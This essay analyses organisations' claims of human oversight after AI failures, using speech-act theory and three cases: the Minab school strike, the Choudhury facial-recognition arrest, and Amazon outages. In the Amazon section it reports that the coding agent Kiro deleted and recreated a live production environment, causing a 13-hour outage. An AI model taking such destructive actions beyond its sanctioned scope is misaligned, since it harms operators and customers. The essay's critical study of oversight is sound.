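# Claims of human oversight after AI failures, and what they commit anyone to

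## What a claim of human oversight says and what it leaves open

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person monitors, checks, approves or can stop what an automated system does. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan after software has marked it, a civil servant who signs benefit decisions that a program has drafted, and a driver who watches the road while the car steers itself. Legislators rely on human oversight because machines make mistakes and an attentive person can catch some of them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for the systems it classes as high-risk.

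When a company's or public body's AI system has hurt someone or wrongly refused a payment, the organisation often replies that a person made the final decision, that the person using the system misused it, or that staff will check its output in future. An oversight statement is a public statement, made after a failure, that a human was or will be checking or deciding. The failure may be in the system, such as a wrong answer, or in its use, such as applying a reasonable answer to the wrong case. Cases where the parties disagree about whether AI played any part also count, because "a person did this" is then one side's account of the facts as well as of the blame.

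### In the loop and on the loop

These statements most often use the phrase "human in the loop". In its strict sense, it means that the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human "on the loop", the output takes effect unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the system would produce nothing without the person, the person was in the loop; if it would keep producing outputs, the person was at most on it. The difference matters after a failure because a person in the loop must have approved the bad output, while a person on the loop may not have looked at it.

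Public usage is much looser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is there to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies labels and corrections that the model learns from. A company could therefore say it has humans in the loop because workers labelled its training data, even if nobody ever sees an individual output.

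"Human oversight" is a broader term still. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who watches the system in real time from one who reads the logs daily or weekly and can change only what the system does later. They also include a person who sets limits before the system runs and does not watch it. All of these are oversight of a sort, but a weekly review of the logs does not help someone the system has already harmed.

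The language of human oversight is even less clear when applied to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks of many steps on their own. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, but a periodic look at the overall pattern would not be detailed enough to protect, for example, one correspondent's confidence. They propose that she write rules and conditions for escalation beforehand, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. "A human was in the loop" may not refer to any particular moment in such a system's operation.

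Even where the moment is clear, a person's position shows only that they could have made a difference. They may still have been subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it failed to flag, despite other available evidence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives an example. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program.

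Rubber-stamping goes further than automation bias. It means approving output without an assessment that could have led to a different result. An officer with automation bias may be trying hard to judge well, while a rubber-stamper is not judging. Both count as being in the loop because the output needs their signature. EU data protection guidelines require more than a signature. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that under these guidelines a decision is still "based solely on automated processing" if someone routinely applies machine-made profiles without influencing the result. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns American policymakers that they may be confusing human presence with human judgment.

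### Describing, blaming and promising

A claim of human oversight describes what happened ("a human decided"), attributes fault ("user error") or makes a promise ("we will add review"). "User error" counts as an oversight claim because it implies that a human was in charge at the moment of failure. The three kinds often appear in one press release, but they commit the speaker to different things. Speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking, helps to separate them.

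The theory begins with the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he started from utterances such as "I name this ship", which perform an act rather than report one, and concluded that stating a fact is also an act. Anyone who states something is committed to other statements, and their later remarks will be in or out of order as a result.

The American philosopher John Searle then sorted speech acts by their purpose and by their "direction of fit" between words and world. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, he illustrates direction of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can correct the word. But if the shopper was supposed to buy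 bacon, crossing it off his list doesn't fix the mistake. The author of a description can likewise fix an error by correcting the words, but someone who breaks a promise can't fix that by rewording it.

Searle writes a speech act as F(*p*), where *p* is the content and F is the force with which the speaker puts it forward. The same *p* can take different forces. "A person reviews every refusal" may be a report of what happens today or an announcement of a new policy, and the English present tense does not show which. A company that publishes this sentence after a scandal can later pick whichever reading suits it.

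The description "A human made the decision" is true or false, and asserting it creates obligations to the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, on which an assertion commits the speaker to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and authorises hearers to assert whatever follows from it. On John MacFarlane's version, a speaker who meets a proper challenge, such as a reporter's "How do you know?", must give grounds, refer the challenger to someone on whose word the speaker relied, or withdraw the claim. Austin adds that people are sometimes in no position to state a thing at all. Someone who has not looked into the next room can only guess how many people are in it, and a press officer speaking an hour after an accident may well be guessing too.

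However, the claim that "a human made the decision" implies only that some person did something on which the outcome depended, not that the person read the file, understood it, or had any practical way to decide differently.

Blame, in the sense of holding someone responsible, commits the speaker to more. Austin counts it among the verdicts, which are findings on evidence that can turn out merited or unmerited. Anyone who issues the verdict "user error" has to stand behind the claims that the user had adequate instructions, could see what was happening and could have acted otherwise, and that the system behaved as its maker had led people to expect. The verdict's force also depends on who issues it. Searle points out that some findings take effect by authority, so that a player is out once the umpire's call stands, whatever the facts. A court's finding of fault has that kind of force, but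 a manufacturer's finding about its own product is only one party's claim.

Some statements assume part of their content. "Our reviewer failed to spot the error" assumes that there was a reviewer, and so does the denial that the reviewer failed. Philosophers usually call this a presupposition, and the standard test for one is whether the assumption remains when the statement is denied. A critic who argues about whether the reviewer should have spotted the error has already conceded that a review took place, which may be the point in doubt.

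A promise such as "we will add human review" cannot be checked against present facts, because the speaker has yet to keep or break it. Austin insists that a promise made in bad faith is still a promise, so a critic does not have to show what the executives privately intended. But he also notes that there are many steps between an undertaking and a mere declaration of intention, such as "shall do my best to" and "shall probably". Companies use these weaker forms freely, and a statement like "We are exploring additional review" commits a company, at most, to exploring.

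There remain sentences too vague to be false or broken. Austin's example is "France is hexagonal", which he thinks good enough for a general and useless to a geographer; it is a rough description, neither true nor false. Philosophers disagree about whether an utterance with unsettled content asserts anything. Elizabeth Fricker has argued that it does not, and several others have objected. The practical result is similar on either view, because on Brandom's account what a speaker has to defend depends on what the words imply, and vague words imply little. Austin's stress on purpose is useful as well. A phrase that is adequate in a product brochure may be no answer at all to someone whom the product has injured. (These are commitments to an audience. Whether a court would enforce any of them is a separate question.)

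### The five particulars

A claim of human oversight is definite enough to test only if the speaker specifies five things: how competent the reviewer is, how much time each case gets, what information and power the reviewer has, who answers for a failed review, and what record proves the review took place. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask much the same about any system with a human in the loop, including what options, data and time the person has and what accountability and liability attach to their decisions.

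Competence comes first because a reviewer will tend to defer to a system that appears more expert than they are. The EDPS describes operators who don't feel qualified enough to challenge outputs based on complex or specialised data. The word "human" in an oversight statement doesn't specify the reviewer's competence, since it applies equally to a consultant radiologist and a temporary worker in their first week.

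Time is the easiest to work out, if someone discloses the figures. If one reviewer handles 400 outputs in an eight-hour day, each output gets 72 seconds, without allowing for breaks. That may be enough to check a postcode but far too little to review a medical history. A driver supervising a self-steering car can have only a second or two to react. The EDPS therefore relies on human intervention only where the operator has time to react and an interface that allows intervention.

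A reviewer with plenty of time may still see only the system's recommendation, or may see all the relevant information but be unable to act on it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. It had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS that group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Limits can also be informal. Some operators do not override a system because they fear what will happen to them if it later proves right. A reviewer's power here therefore means the power they can use in practice, which may be less than their job description grants.

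A claim of human oversight can also leave open who is accountable when the review fails. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) examined the web pages of four chatbot developers, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that none identified who on the staff, in management or on the board was accountable for responsible AI. If nobody senior is accountable, blame can fall on the reviewer, who may have had little control over the system. Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone".

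Without a record, the other four particulars are unsupported assertions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, apart from a commitment on public reporting, the companies' pledges specified no way for the public to verify what they had done. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks organisations to define oversight clearly and document it properly, whatever the level of risk. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the checklist, observes that a governance document may keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person limited time and information. A useful record therefore has to come from the workflow, and should include the override rate, which is the share of machine outputs that reviewers reject or change.

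The sentence "All outputs are subject to human oversight" is invented but typical, and it gives none of the five particulars. "All" sounds strict, but "subject to" means only that oversight can happen, just as airline luggage is subject to search although officers open few of the bags. The sentence is true if an expert reads every output before release, but also if an employee looks at a sample once a month or an engineer is able to switch the system off. To show it false, a critic would have to prove that there was some output nobody could check or stop in any way, and an outsider has almost no means of proving that.

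Suppose that the speaker is an insurer whose system proposes which claims to refuse. A version that could fail might read:

> From 1 March, no refusal goes out until a claims handler with at least two years' experience has read the claimant's own documents and signed the refusal. No handler signs more than 30 refusals a day. Any handler can pay a claim against the system's advice without asking a manager. The head of claims is responsible for every refusal that goes out without this review. We log who opened each file, when, and what they decided. Claimants can get the log entry for their own case within 14 days, and every three months we publish the number of proposed refusals and the number that handlers overturned.

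Outsiders can catch the insurer breaking this commitment. A claimant can ask for the log entry and find no name in it, or find that the handler opened a forty-page file and signed nine seconds later. A former handler can disclose a day with 90 signatures, and anyone can notice that the quarterly figures have not appeared. The new text covers less than the old one because it leaves out claims that the system proposes to pay, but it commits the insurer to far more. It does not guarantee good decisions. Thirty refusals in an eight-hour day leave 16 minutes for each, and a handler can spend all 16 and still defer to the system. The override rate cannot show whether this is happening, because an excellent system and inattentive handlers would both produce a low rate. Companies prefer the vaguer sentence because a precise one gives claimants and their lawyers something to quote.

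### "Humanwashing"

Some researchers would stop describing people as "in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase borrows the language of control engineering for systems that contain no such loop. In an engineering loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A person who monitors and operates a remote robot this way is in the loop. In the everyday sense, colleagues keep someone "in the loop" by passing on news, usually without expecting that person to act. Most automated decisions fit neither sense well. Information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, but the decision is not routinely sent back to each source. When a lender's program turns down an applicant, for instance, nothing need return to the employer or the bank that supplied the data. The paper allows one exception, systems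 that learn from human feedback while in use, but points out that learning loops are not there to provide oversight.

They argue that the borrowed phrase reassures people by suggesting a machine under control. They call such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing its downsides. They draw on Ben Green's 2022 survey of policies on government algorithms, which found that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether it refers to training or to decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether any work has shown that effect.

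The argument from engineering is the weaker part of this criticism. A term's meaning can change, and Baum and Laux define "in the loop" precisely, as a gate that doesn't require a return path. Some organisations also build a slow loop around their decision systems, in which developers study weeks of output and retrain the model. A safeguard can work even if the metaphor for it is poor. The request for evidence of an effect is harder to evade, since it applies whatever the arrangement is called. The charge of humanwashing concerns a company's purpose in using the language. A critic can rarely establish that purpose from the wording, but can see that the company has left out the particulars.

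A company could fairly reply that a short phrase in a press statement may stand for a detailed internal procedure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting human oversight and sketches how it might apply to software that looks for bleeding in head scans. In that example, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, safety officers watch for a decline in the software's performance, a separate program keeps records for the audit, and the hospital sets aside time for the review. A hospital that did all this could honestly summarize it to a newspaper as "our clinicians oversee the system."

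The reply holds as long as the speaker can produce the procedure on request, as Brandom's account of assertion would suggest. The request need not come from the public. A hospital involved in a lawsuit, for example, may have decent reasons to keep its staffing records out of the newspapers, but it can still show them to a regulator or a judge. If an organisation first wrote the procedure down after the failure, the document may support a promise about future cases, but it is not evidence that anyone reviewed the case that failed.

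## Statements that a human made the decision

Two cases from 2026 show how little it can mean to say that a human made the decision. In one, eleven days after missiles hit an Iranian school, an American admiral spoke about how his forces choose targets, and the head of an AI company later made a similar claim about the strike itself. In the other, an English police force explained why it had arrested the wrong man. Both cases drew heavy press coverage, which makes them easier to check, but two selected cases cannot show how common such wording is. Finding that out would take a sample of statements from AI incidents of every kind, chosen without regard to what the organisations said.

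### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The school stood beside or within a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images had shown signs of the school for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis of the images, reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

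The United States has come close to admitting that it hit the school. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by 12 March the military had opened a formal investigation and that, according to an anonymous official, a preliminary assessment had found American forces at fault. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom) and led the war, told a House committee that his staff had examined 39 reported strikes on schools and health facilities. He said that only the one in Minab "correlated" with a US strike (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026) and that the other 38 had not involved US munitions. But when a congressman asked him to acknowledge a mistake, he pointed to the investigation.

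AI's role is much less clear. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven also takes in material from Claude, Anthropic's language model, which scans and summarises documents. None of this shows that either program selected the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, and that Claude did not directly create targets.

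A week later the news site Semafor published a different explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the analysts who spend years building lists of targets for possible wars. They said the IRGC compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning that analysts had selected it in advance. According to the sources, the analysts had failed to notice changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or not entered it in the database. Much of this is inference from how the military usually works. The sources described what reviewers "would have" done, and did not know whether anyone had asked for a closer look at this site.

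Later reports support their claim that the data was old, but not their claim that the software was not at fault. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a US senator, cited public reporting that one analyst had questioned the intelligence on the building as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating it as a target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), summarises press reports, based on US officials, that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI, but it does not explain what relying on AI involved. The two accounts are compatible, since analysts could have left an outdated entry in a database and later staff could have trusted software's ranking of it without checking. The Pentagon's investigation could settle whether AI contributed, but as of 26 November, almost nine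 months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings.

### "Humans will always make final decisions"

Cooper made his statement in a video on 11 March. That week more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes and whether it would investigate the school bombing as a war crime. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said, as well as what not to shoot and when. In the next sentence he praised AI tools for doing in seconds what once took hours or days. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he named no AI system. He also didn't mention the school in the passage about AI. He was defending how his forces choose targets in general.

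"Will always" can be a promise about the rest of the war, which would not cover 28 February. It can also describe a standing practice, which would mean that someone in the American chain of command decided to fire at the school. Cooper's testimony in May does not fit well with this second reading, because he would not say that his forces had made a mistake or even that they had carried out the strike.

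A final decision can be entirely human and still come too late to catch a mistake. If Semafor's sources are right, the mistake that killed the children happened long before the war, when someone drew up or renewed a list. Whoever gave the last approval was choosing from a list that already contained the error.

Cooper spoke only of "humans" and "leaders" and did not describe their competence as reviewers. Albergotti's sources mention intelligence analysts, military lawyers who scrutinise the target list, and reviewers who look again shortly before a strike. These jobs need different skills. A lawyer can say whether it is lawful to bomb a barracks but may be no better than anyone else at telling from a photograph whether a building is still a barracks. Michigan Public reported that, before the war, Hegseth had dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office Congress had created to prevent accidental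 strikes on civilians.

Cooper gave a speed only for the machines. Albergotti puts the last human review at 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers get through all the targets in that period, and US forces hit more than 1,000 on the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for checking targets was "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough for control when AI shortens the time to intervene.

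Better information might have saved the school even at that pace. Albergotti notes that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military also missed a note that the site was a school. When journalists asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about flaws in its databases, a spokesperson said in general terms that its analysts' work was thorough. That reply is another claim of human oversight with the same gaps as Cooper's.

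Reviewers seem to have had considerable formal power. Military experts told Albergotti that a site recognised as a school would come off the target list, and that a reviewer who saw something odd could send the images for a pixel-by-pixel comparison by computer. But if the reports about the 2019 warning are right, an analyst noticed something odd and the site stayed on the list. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target once someone has raised a concern. The answer would show whether an analyst with doubts can stop a strike or can only record them.

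Cooper did not say who is accountable for a wrong decision, and nobody has said since. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

The last particular is the record, and an earlier strike gives reason to doubt that the military keeps an adequate one. In February 2024 US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer said afterwards that machine learning had helped find the targets, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, a 20-year-old student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. For their joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Centcom spokesperson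 replied that there was no indication anyone had used AI, and then that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

The second answer undermines the first, because an absence of indications means little if the system would not preserve them. It also affects Cooper's claim. The military may well log who approved each strike, but if it cannot tell which strikes relied on AI, it cannot identify the approvals that were supposed to check the AI and examine whether they did. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

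### "A human made that final call"

In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than Cooper and applied the claim to Minab itself. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, the journalist Emily Chang asked him whether Claude had played a role in the strike. Amodei called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He described what had happened as "Claude assists, but a human makes the final call," and concluded, "So a human made that final call, not Claude."

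The "so" shows that Amodei was reasoning from a general rule to a case he knew little about. Chang pointed out that the school had a website and asked whether Claude should have spotted it. "The principle that was obeyed here is a human makes the final decision," Amodei answered, and immediately added that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. Stan (2026) built her report, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, around that admission. Someone who does not know how the military used a program is poorly placed to say that the military obeyed a rule about using it. An officer who did know could have told him, but he did not say that one had.

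His conclusion is still very probably true, since no account of the strike suggests that software launched the missiles by itself, but little follows from it. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon because it refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Amodei told Chang that what she was describing did not violate those red lines. A person's decision satisfies a rule against fully autonomous weapons whether that person took an hour or two seconds, and whether or not the summary in front of them was any good. Amodei gave none of the five particulars, and as a supplier without a view of the operation he may not have had them. He could have said whether Anthropic's terms require the military to keep logs, or whether the company had asked to see any.

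Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accuses Amodei of being quick to shift blame to an unnamed "human". This is a little harsh, since he was also arguing, to the detriment of his company, that machines should not make such decisions alone. But Chang's second question was about the information Claude might have given the military, and Amodei answered it by saying who had the authority. If a reviewer approved a bad target because a summary left out the school, the reviewer made a mistake, but the summary was also faulty.

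### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

The police statement in the second case concerns one decision and is more precise than Cooper's or Amodei's. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, and held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had used software that compares a face with about 19 million police photographs. The software had matched Choudhury with the man in the CCTV footage. His photograph was on file only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

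The force told the press that the arrest was "based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment", which followed "a retrospective facial recognition match". It denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling had influenced it. But it conceded to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

Both explanations can be true. The first gives the officers' reason for arresting him, and the second suggests how he came to their attention. Research for the Home Office found that at certain settings the software wrongly matched 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white ones. If that bias put Choudhury's picture on an officer's screen and the officer then thought he looked like the burglar, the arrest resulted from the software's bias and was also based on a visual assessment. The officer need not have been prejudiced. But both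 explanations are true only if the visual assessment failed to catch the software's mistake. The press statement can therefore still be accurate about what the officers did, but the concession makes it a much weaker defence.

The officers' assessment depended on the match. They looked at Choudhury's photograph because the software had picked it, and by the force's account they did so after the match. Knowing the software's answer may have swayed them, which would be automation bias, but nothing published shows what they were thinking.

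Another problem would remain even if they had ignored the software's output. Suppose, to invent a figure, that an officer would mistake only one stranger in 10,000 for the man in the footage. If a suspect had been found some other way, such as by a fingerprint, a resemblance would be strong extra evidence. But the officer would wrongly accept about 1,900 of 19 million photographs, and the software is designed to find faces like those. An innocent person selected by the software would therefore have a much higher than one in 10,000 chance of passing the officer's check. Because the officer and the software both compare faces for resemblance, their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

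Evidence other than the visual check would have helped more. Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, lists what he thinks the officers disregarded: his client lived over 100 miles from the crime, had no convictions, and was more than four years older than in the photograph. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and is suing the police, but the force could easily dispute these facts if they were wrong. Choudhury also offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. The force could also have made the visual check more independent by asking an officer who had not seen the match to look for the burglar among several similar faces.

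The police statement tells the public more about the review than Cooper's does. It says that the investigating officers did the review by comparing a face with CCTV footage after a software match. It does not say how long they looked. Nor does it say whether they had any training in comparing faces, which the police inspectorate is reviewing.

The officers clearly had the power to decide not to seek an arrest, and they also seem to have had enough information. According to Choudhury, the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him said they knew he was not the suspect after looking at the footage and his picture. According to Gould, they realised it when they saw him. If the pictures were enough, as Choudhury's account suggests, the officers who made the first assessment could have reached the right answer from the material they already had, and the case did not need a better-informed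 reviewer.

The force apologised for Choudhury's distress but accepted no fault. An officer told him there was no need to raise his case for "wider organisational learning" because a strategic review of facial recognition was already under way. Responsibility is also split between two forces, since Thames Valley requested the arrest and Hampshire Police carried it out. The force has not pointed to any record of the assessment. A note made before the arrest, listing which features the officer compared and which did not match, would be better evidence than the press statement. The absence of such a note would also be informative, because the College of Policing's guidance, as Gould quotes it, treats matches as "investigative leads only", which implies that someone investigates them.

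### Reasons for saying little

Armed forces, police and companies can have good reasons to keep these statements brief. An enemy who knew why reviewers reject targets could disguise a barracks so that they would reject it. An investigation may overturn the first account, and publishing a detailed one can influence what witnesses remember. Lawyers also tell clients facing a claim not to describe their procedures, because the claimant may then prove that staff did not follow them. Cooper had an investigation to consider when he testified, and Thames Valley Police had Choudhury's complaint.

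These are reasons to stay silent, and an organisation that cannot yet discuss the facts can say so. But if it says that a human made the decision, it has set aside that caution to disclose the one fact that reflects well on it, and people can reasonably ask for some of the others.

American commanders have also disclosed flattering details about their operations. In the same video, Cooper gave the number of targets his forces had hit. According to the Airwars investigation, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said publicly that a targeting team of 20 using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It is hard to see why the qualifications of a targeting team's members should be secret if the size of the team is not.

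Details about competence and accountability are the easiest to disclose. The Pentagon could say what training a target reviewer must have and which office answers for a wrong approval, without naming a person or a place. It could also say whether reviewers must check the date of their satellite images and look for schools on public maps, since Iran's forces have the same maps. Two of Kaine's questions, on how analysts report concerns about a target and what happens next, are only about formal procedures. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks governments for immediate transparency about AI's role.

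The military has a stronger case for keeping secret how long reviewers spend on each target during a war, because an enemy that knew the reviewers' limits might try to overwhelm them. Members of Congress with security clearances could still see the figures, and the public could get an average after the fighting ends. The military can also confirm that it keeps a log, and that the log marks AI-assisted targets, without publishing any of it. Such marking is feasible, since Whitworth has said that his agency created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI.

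The open investigation is a good reason to withhold conclusions about Minab, but that reason has weakened with time. On 10 March the White House promised a full report. In May Cooper told the House committee that the investigation was nearly finished and agreed to publish an unclassified version. By late June a Senate committee had voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (carried in The Jerusalem Post as *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The ordinary procedure for approving a target existed before the strike, so an investigation that began in March cannot explain indefinitely why nobody will describe that procedure.

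Legal advice is the strongest of the three reasons in Choudhury's case, because Thames Valley Police can hardly be expected to publish its officers' notes while he is suing. But the force could describe the training it gives officers who compare faces and say whether they must write down their reasons. It could also publish how often its officers reject the software's matches. Without that override rate, nobody outside the force can tell whether an officer's "own visual assessment" often differs from the software's.

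## Promises of more human review

Outsiders can seldom find out what a target reviewer or a police officer did before a failure. They may be able to see whether someone keeps a promise of more human review, because it concerns the future, but only if they can tell what would count as breaking it. Amazon, OpenAI and two US federal judges have made such promises since October 2025. One of the judges, who runs a small office of law clerks, made the most precise one.

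### Amazon's outage and "mandatory peer review"

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed for 13 hours. The public learned of it two months later from the Financial Times. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up the service ran on. The technology news site The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper about two such outages. The employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

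Amazon replied within a day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The company also said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

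The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", which made this an access problem and "not an AI autonomy issue". But if Kiro chose to delete the environment, the excess permissions explain only why nothing stopped it. Amazon's best point is that a person or an ordinary script could have done equal damage with the same role. That is a good reason to fix the role's permissions, but it doesn't show that Kiro's choice played no part.

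It is also unclear whether "user error" means a mistake by the engineer who used Kiro or by whoever set up the role. An engineer may not know everything that a role configured by someone else allows.

Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If the engineer had left that setting on, a human approved the deletion, but if the engineer had turned it off, perhaps nobody did. The senior employee's account suggests the second, and Amazon's statement fits both. A better reviewer would address a careless approval, but a missing approval calls for a setting that engineers can't switch off.

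Amazon's stated remedy was "mandatory peer review for production access", where production means the live systems that customers use. The Stack noticed that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Amazon also left unclear what the peer reviews. In software, peer review usually means that a colleague reads a change before it goes live, but Amazon promised review for *access*. That could accurately describe a colleague approving an engineer's role once, after which an agent could use the role for months with nobody looking. It could also describe a colleague approving every command, who would see a deletion coming but might have to deal with hundreds of requests a day.

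"Peer" normally means someone of similar standing, so one junior engineer could review another's work. The reviewer might also have AI read it. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that the volume of AI-written code may overwhelm human testers, who will then turn to AI for help.

The strongest part of Amazon's promise is that review will be mandatory, and there is reason to think it needs to be. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. The company behind the survey, SonarSource, sells tools for checking code, so it gains from such a result. Still, the results suggest that developers often skip checks they know they need.

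Amazon probably has records that would show whether the reviews take place. It has an internal process for writing up errors, and Rosner-Uddin reports that it produced a post-mortem on the December outage. But The Stack found that Amazon publishes a full post-mortem on only about one incident a year.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denied

Less than three weeks later a similar argument broke out over Amazon's shopping site. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained of a failure in early March that left customers unable to check out or see prices. On 10 March the retail business held what an internal note called a "deep dive" into its recent outages. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of AI as "not yet fully established", according to a Financial Times report that Ars Technica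 (2026) carried under the headline *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. The newspaper also reported an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. It said the meeting was a regular weekly meeting, only one of the incidents involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. A week later, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the company as saying that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let an engineering team's "user error" spread too far. Nolan also cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI from the internal document before the meeting.

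Some of this may be a matter of definition. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes trouble on the site to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. If an engineer followed that advice, the incident involved no AI-written code, and Amazon could call it user error even though an AI contributed to it. Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule may also be accurate, for instance if Treadwell proposed a rule that the company never adopted.

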